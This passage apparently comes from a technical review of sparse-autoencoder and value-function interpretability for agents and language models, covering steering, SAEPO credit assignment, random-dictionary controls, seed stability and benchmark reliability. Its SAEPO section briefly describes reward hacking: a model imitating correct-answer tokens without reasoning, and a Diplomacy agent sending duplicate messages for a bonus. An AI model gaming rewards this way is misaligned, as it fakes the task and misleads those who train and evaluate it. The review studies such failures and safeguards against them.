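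If a model uses a value function, changing the signal should shift its choices to match the new value. Lowering the signal halfway through a sound solution should make the model more likely to abandon it, and raising the signal during a poor one should make it persist. Setting neurons to zero and counting wrong answers doesn't test this, because removing anything essential to the model would also cause wrong answers.

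The dopamine neurons were useful in a search. At the end of each paragraph, the model wrote four candidate continuations and the search kept the one with the highest predicted TD error. Averaged over three models, accuracy on the mathematics problems was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% when the search picked candidates at random and 67.3% when it used the model's own estimate of how likely each candidate was to be correct. The search program, rather than the model, uses the signal to make decisions. Similarly, a robot's policy behaves the same way whether or not the failure detector raises an alarm.

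### Using features to assign credit during training

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same credit, so a decisive step in a correct proof earns no more than a filler word. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEPO*, use SAE features to divide the credit more finely. The model writes several answers to the same question, and a checker sorts them into correct and incorrect. For each token, the method compares its features with those of tokens in the other answers, giving most weight to the closest matches. The token's score is

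S = ρ(s⁺ − s⁻), with ρ = 2 min(c, i) / (c + i)

where s⁺ and s⁻ are its average similarity to the correct and incorrect answers, and c and i are the numbers of correct and incorrect answers. With two correct answers out of eight, ρ is 0.5, so a token with similarities of 0.8 and 0.6 scores 0.1. The method normalises the scores and adds them to the usual credit for the final answer.

Zhao and colleagues tested three language models with between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters on six mathematics and two coding benchmarks. Adding SAEPO to the training algorithms raised average accuracy by up to 6.63% in mathematics and 5.57% in coding. The trained model doesn't need the SAE, so using it takes no extra compute. These gains show that the features carry a useful training signal, but not that their human labels are right, because the score depends on similarity between lists of features and doesn't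 use the labels. Computing the score from dense activations instead would show how much the sparse code contributes.

The SAE stays frozen while the model changes, so a feature's meaning can drift. A direction that once marked "checking the result" may come to mark something else as training shifts the activations, even if nothing rewards the change. The model may also learn to earn reward by writing tokens that resemble those in correct answers without doing the reasoning. The Diplomacy agent similarly sent duplicate messages to earn a bonus that was probably meant to encourage negotiation.

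SAEPO has some protection against this. The checker still rewards correct answers, and the method recalculates every score from the model's current answers. If the model started adding "let me check this" to all its answers, the phrase would be about as common in incorrect answers as in correct ones, and its score would fall towards zero. The labels could still become wrong, however, because a feature can change its meaning and still distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. To detect that, researchers could run the original and trained models on the same texts and check whether each feature still responds to the same passages. They could then steer the feature in both models and see whether it has the same effect.

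## How can a real basis be told from an artefact?

A set of parts can be useful, as in SAEPO, even if its labels are wrong. To count as a real description of an agent, the parts should preserve the agent's behaviour and depend more on the agent than on the random seed, dictionary size or penalty used to produce them.

### Small errors that matter and large ones that don't

Suppose the true Q-values of two actions are 1.00 and 0.98. An approximation that is 0.02 too low for the better action and 0.02 too high for the other reverses their order, so the agent picks the worse action. Making this mistake once reduces the return by 0.02, but with γ = 0.9, an agent that makes it at every step loses 0.02/(1 − 0.9) = 0.2.

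Adding the same amount to both Q-values in a state changes none of the agent's choices, even if the amount is large and differs from state to state.

There is a limit on how much return a value error can cost. Suppose V̂ is within ε of the optimal value function V* in every state, and the agent knows the rewards and transition probabilities. It acts greedily, which means that it picks the action with the highest

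r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) V̂(s′)

The error in V̂ shifts each action's score by at most γε. The agent can therefore prefer a worse action only if that action is worse by at most 2γε. It may lose this much at every step, discounted by γ each time, so from any starting state

lost return ≤ 2γε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = 2γε/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the limit is 1.8. If the agent compares approximate Q-values directly, the errors are not first discounted by one step, so the limit is 2ε/(1 − γ) = 2.0.

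An agent can lose the full 1.8. Suppose it can stay in a room for a reward of −0.18 per step, or leave for a reward of 0 and receive no further rewards. Both states have an optimal value of 0, but the estimates are 0.1 for the room and −0.1 for the place outside. Staying then scores −0.18 + 0.9 × 0.1 = −0.09, and leaving scores 0.9 × (−0.1) = −0.09. An agent that always breaks the tie by staying receives −0.18 at every step, for a discounted total of −1.8.

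In most environments the limit is too loose to be useful. Returns in the five-by-five grid lie between 0 and 1, so the loss can't exceed 1 and a guarantee that it is at most 1.8 adds nothing. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.1 there would require ε to be below 0.006. Measuring the agent's return when it acts on the approximation is more informative. If the goal is to explain the agent rather than replace it, one should also count how often the approximation leads to the same action as the original.

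### Would a random dictionary do as well?

A description can preserve behaviour perfectly even if its parts are arbitrary, as with the three equally accurate pairs in the two-room example. Most of the evidence on whether SAEs have this problem comes from language models.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on artificial activations with known features, much as Olshausen and Field had used artificial images. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and combined about 20 of them in each example. The SAEs had the correct dictionary size and number of active features.

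When all features were equally common, top-k SAEs recovered 99.9% of them. Three other types (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones) explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost no features (BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200). When some features were much rarer than others, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. Top-k recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones. Missing rare features is a concern for agents, because a danger that appears in only a few episodes may matter more than anything that appears in most of them.

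Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on two language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, and compared them with partly random versions. One version had a frozen decoder, so its feature directions stayed random and it learned only when each feature should be active. Another had a frozen encoder, so its rules for when features are active stayed random, except for their thresholds, and it learned the directions. The table gives scores for Gemma 2 2B.

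| Measure | Fully trained | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy of the best single feature at detecting a concept (chance is 0.50) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Changing one fact about a subject without changing others | 0.72–0.74 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

A "soft-frozen" version came much closer. It explained 0.79 of the variance, did at least as well at editing facts, and scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the trained SAE. Its directions could move during training as long as their cosine similarity with their random starting directions stayed at 0.8 or above. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

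A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point still has considerable room to learn. It can reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that starting point, whereas two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The strictly frozen versions are fairer controls, and they did clearly worse at reconstruction and editing.

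The trained SAE had little or no advantage in concept detection. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of features, some will match almost any concept by chance. Anyone who searches an agent's dictionary for a feature that matches "key" or "bucket 2" could also find one by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a rejection of SAEs.

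### Would another run find the same parts?

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired the features of the two SAEs to maximize total similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

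The two SAEs for Pythia 160M, a small language model, shared 42% of their 32,768 features. The two for Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of 131,000 features, shared 30%. Paulo and Belrose then compared nine SAEs for Pythia, and about 35% of a typical SAE's features had no match in any of the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap, and larger dictionaries reduced it. SAEs trained with the absolute-value penalty were more stable than top-k SAEs.

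A feature that appears in only one run can still be meaningful. Shared features were easier to describe on average, but many unshared ones had accurate descriptions. One of these was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single run therefore seems to miss many interpretable features, which makes its dictionary a poor inventory of what the network represents.

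Agreement between runs does not prove that a feature is real either. In the two-room example, sparse coding would produce the same pair of parts every time only because its penalty favours them.

### Dictionary size and the choice of coordinates

If SAEs found the network's basic units, enlarging the dictionary would eventually stop changing the features they find. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this on the language models GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete, and made of units that can't be divided further.

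One way to test whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is complete is to add features from a larger SAE. If the reconstruction improves, the smaller SAE was missing something. In a GPT-2 SAE with 1,536 features, 657 had no close counterpart in an SAE with 768, and adding features of this kind to the smaller SAE tended to reduce its reconstruction error.

One test of whether features are indivisible was to train a second SAE on the feature directions of a 49,152-feature dictionary. A feature for Albert Einstein split into parts for science, famous people, Germany and a few others, including words that start with E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time. But the second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the parts don't fully account for the features.

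The sparsity penalty helps explain why large dictionaries contain such combinations. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes as perpendicular directions of length 1. If the dictionary has six features, one for each colour and shape, a blue square is represented by "blue" and "square", and the coefficients sum to 2. If it has nine features, one for each combination, a blue square is represented by "blue square" alone, with a coefficient of 1.41. The penalty is therefore lower for the nine combinations, even though the six features describe the network better.

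A robot policy's features for "grasping" and "red bowl" could merge in the same way into one that looks like a memory of a single scene. Features tied to particular scenes may therefore partly reflect the dictionary's size. For the same reason, it is risky to infer a "true" number of features from one dictionary, as DuPlessie suggested for Ms. Pacman. Leask and colleagues still consider SAEs useful, and recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

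The scale of the inputs matters too. A policy network's last layer may amplify some directions in its activations much more than others. If it multiplies one direction by 100 and another by 1, an error in the first adds 10,000 times as much to the squared error of the action scores as an equal error in the second. In *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, Xiao and Wilson (2026) compared SAEs trained on such scores with SAEs trained on the same information with the amplification removed.

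On artificial data, SAEs did best in the coordinates in which the features were originally sparse. When those were the unamplified coordinates, average similarity to the true features was 0.84 without amplification and 0.50 with it. When they were the amplified coordinates, it was 0.84 with amplification and 0.48 without. For a trained agent, nobody knows in advance which coordinates are right, so it makes sense to check whether a feature appears in both.

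### Features that miss their own concept

The examples researchers use to label a feature show what activates it, but not which similar cases fail to. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write ten new texts similar to each feature's examples, then counted how many activated the feature.

The study used a sparse autoencoder with about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that were active on a fifth or fewer. People who did not know where the texts came from judged 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from that feature's real examples. They judged 83% of the real examples the same way, so bad writing doesn't explain the failures.

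Only 6% of the interpretable features failed this test, but Tian and colleagues had first excluded rare features and those that need a long context, which left about a fifth of their sample. Wider SAEs also had lower sensitivity on average. The test is easier with a simulated agent because a researcher can generate new states. If a feature is supposed to mean "a ghost is close", the researcher can put ghosts close to the player in a hundred new positions and count how often the feature activates.

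### How reliable are the benchmarks?

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE tests. He ran each test five times on the same SAE for Gemma 2 2B, changing only the test's random seed. He then used the spread in scores to calculate how far apart two SAEs' scores must be to distinguish them with one run each.

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
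|---|---|---|
| Concept detection with one feature, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Concept detection with one feature, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Accuracy of feature descriptions | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Damage to one class when its top 50 features are removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The last test is almost useless at this setting. With 500 features removed, its score fell as SAEs trained for longer. A test of removing spurious correlations had the same fault, and Chanin advises against using either. He also compared four similar SAE designs, training each from three seeds. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the designs, and four of those seven measured reconstruction.

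Korznikov and colleagues report overall concept detection scores of 0.69 for their random baselines and 0.72 for trained SAEs, using the version with five datasets. If Chanin's threshold applies to their SAEs, this gap of 0.03 is too small for the test to show whether training helped. The strictly frozen versions fall short by about 0.1 in editing, which is far outside the noise.

### The case for SAEs at steering

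AxBench, a benchmark for steering language models, ranked SAEs below simple baselines in 2025. *Steering LLMs?* argues that SAEs can beat such baselines and that poor labels caused much of the earlier failure. It matches each feature to tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", rather than to descriptions written by a language model, and keeps the 50 best matches.

For several of the site's forums, features labelled this way steered the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 about as well as LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. Asking the model to include the topic still worked better. The selection filtered for features with a strong effect on the output, but dropping this filter made little difference. Labels based only on correlation therefore predicted the features' effects surprisingly well.

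The comparison is limited because AxBench used one steering strength for all features, whereas the new tests tuned it for each. The tags were also easier concepts, since prompting also did better on them. Testing fifty well-chosen features from a dictionary of 131,000 shows that some steer behaviour well, but the quality of the others remains unknown.

### Predicting an error and causing it

A feature that is active before an agent fails may cause the failure, or it may just mark difficult situations. Either kind of feature can be used to warn of failure, as in the robot failure detectors, but only a feature that causes failure is worth changing to prevent it.

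Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, looked for both in Gemma 3 models with 1 and 4 billion parameters answering multiple-choice questions from eight datasets. SAE features at the end of the prompt predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.715. The researchers then discarded features that tracked superficial properties, such as the letter of the correct option, the wording of the prompt or the order of the answers. Of 81,304 candidates, 2,205 passed this and several other filters, and they intervened on 55.

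The outcome measure was the gap between the model's score for the correct answer and its score for the strongest wrong one. Changing a selected feature in the question or the answer options moved this gap by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.146 for random features. But in about 41,000 interventions, the changes corrected only 35 wrong answers and made 36 correct ones wrong. At the end of the prompt, where predictions had worked, changing random features moved the gap more than changing selected ones.

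Nourbakhsh and colleagues also adapted HalluSAE, a method for detecting false statements. Its features predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.775, but randomly chosen features reached 0.761. Of its 711 features, 95.5% failed the check for superficial properties. Changing them moved the gap by 1.76 on average, about ten times as much as changing the other features, but did not correct detectably more answers. To support a feature's label, an intervention therefore has to produce the specific change that the label implies, not just a strong effect on the output.

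### A sequence of tests for an agent

The tests below are for a feature dictionary, and those that take less effort come first. Most also work for parts of a value function or policy.

1. Reconstruct the activations, let the agent act on them, and measure its return and how often it chooses the same action as before. If both hold up, the dictionary keeps what the agent needs, though the individual parts may still be arbitrary. Explained variance is no substitute, as the experiments with OpenVLA showed.

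2. Retrain the dictionary from several seeds and at several sizes, then repeat the analysis on separately trained agents. Features that return for the same agent are not accidents of the starting weights. Those that return in other agents probably reflect the task. A feature found in only one agent may still be real, because agents with equal returns can have different policies.

3. Run the same analysis with partly random SAEs, with an SAE on an untrained copy of the agent, and with the original neurons and dense activations. If a random dictionary scores as well, the score doesn't support the features. If dense activations predict equally well, the dictionary's only possible advantage is that people can read it.

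4. Write down what each feature should do, then change it and compare the agent's behaviour with the prediction. The control features should be active about as often and need edits of about the same size, which Nourbakhsh and colleagues admit theirs did not exactly match. Success shows that behaviour depends on that direction in the states tested.

5. Change the environment. In the cheese mazes, a feature that really means "top right" could pass the first four tests as a feature for cheese, but it would not follow the cheese to a new corner.

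6. Ask people to predict what the agent will do in new states. One group sees only the state, another also sees the active features and their labels, and a third sees the same features with shuffled labels. If the group with the correct labels does best, the description is interpretable in the sense that matters. Detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to 75% would take about 150 independent answers per group, for an 80% chance of success.

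Agent studies rarely include more than a few of these tests. Neither Poupart nor Tan and colleagues intervened on their features, but the robot studies by Jin and colleagues and by Ahmed and colleagues included both interventions and random controls.

Tests that use partly random SAEs or human prediction seem to be the least common for agents. The closest to a human prediction test had grandmasters predict AlphaZero's moves, but they learned from example continuations, not labelled features. In the Diplomacy study, people judged which excerpt came later in training. Those judgements are easier to score than predictions of the agent's next move, but they are weaker evidence of whether people understood its policy.
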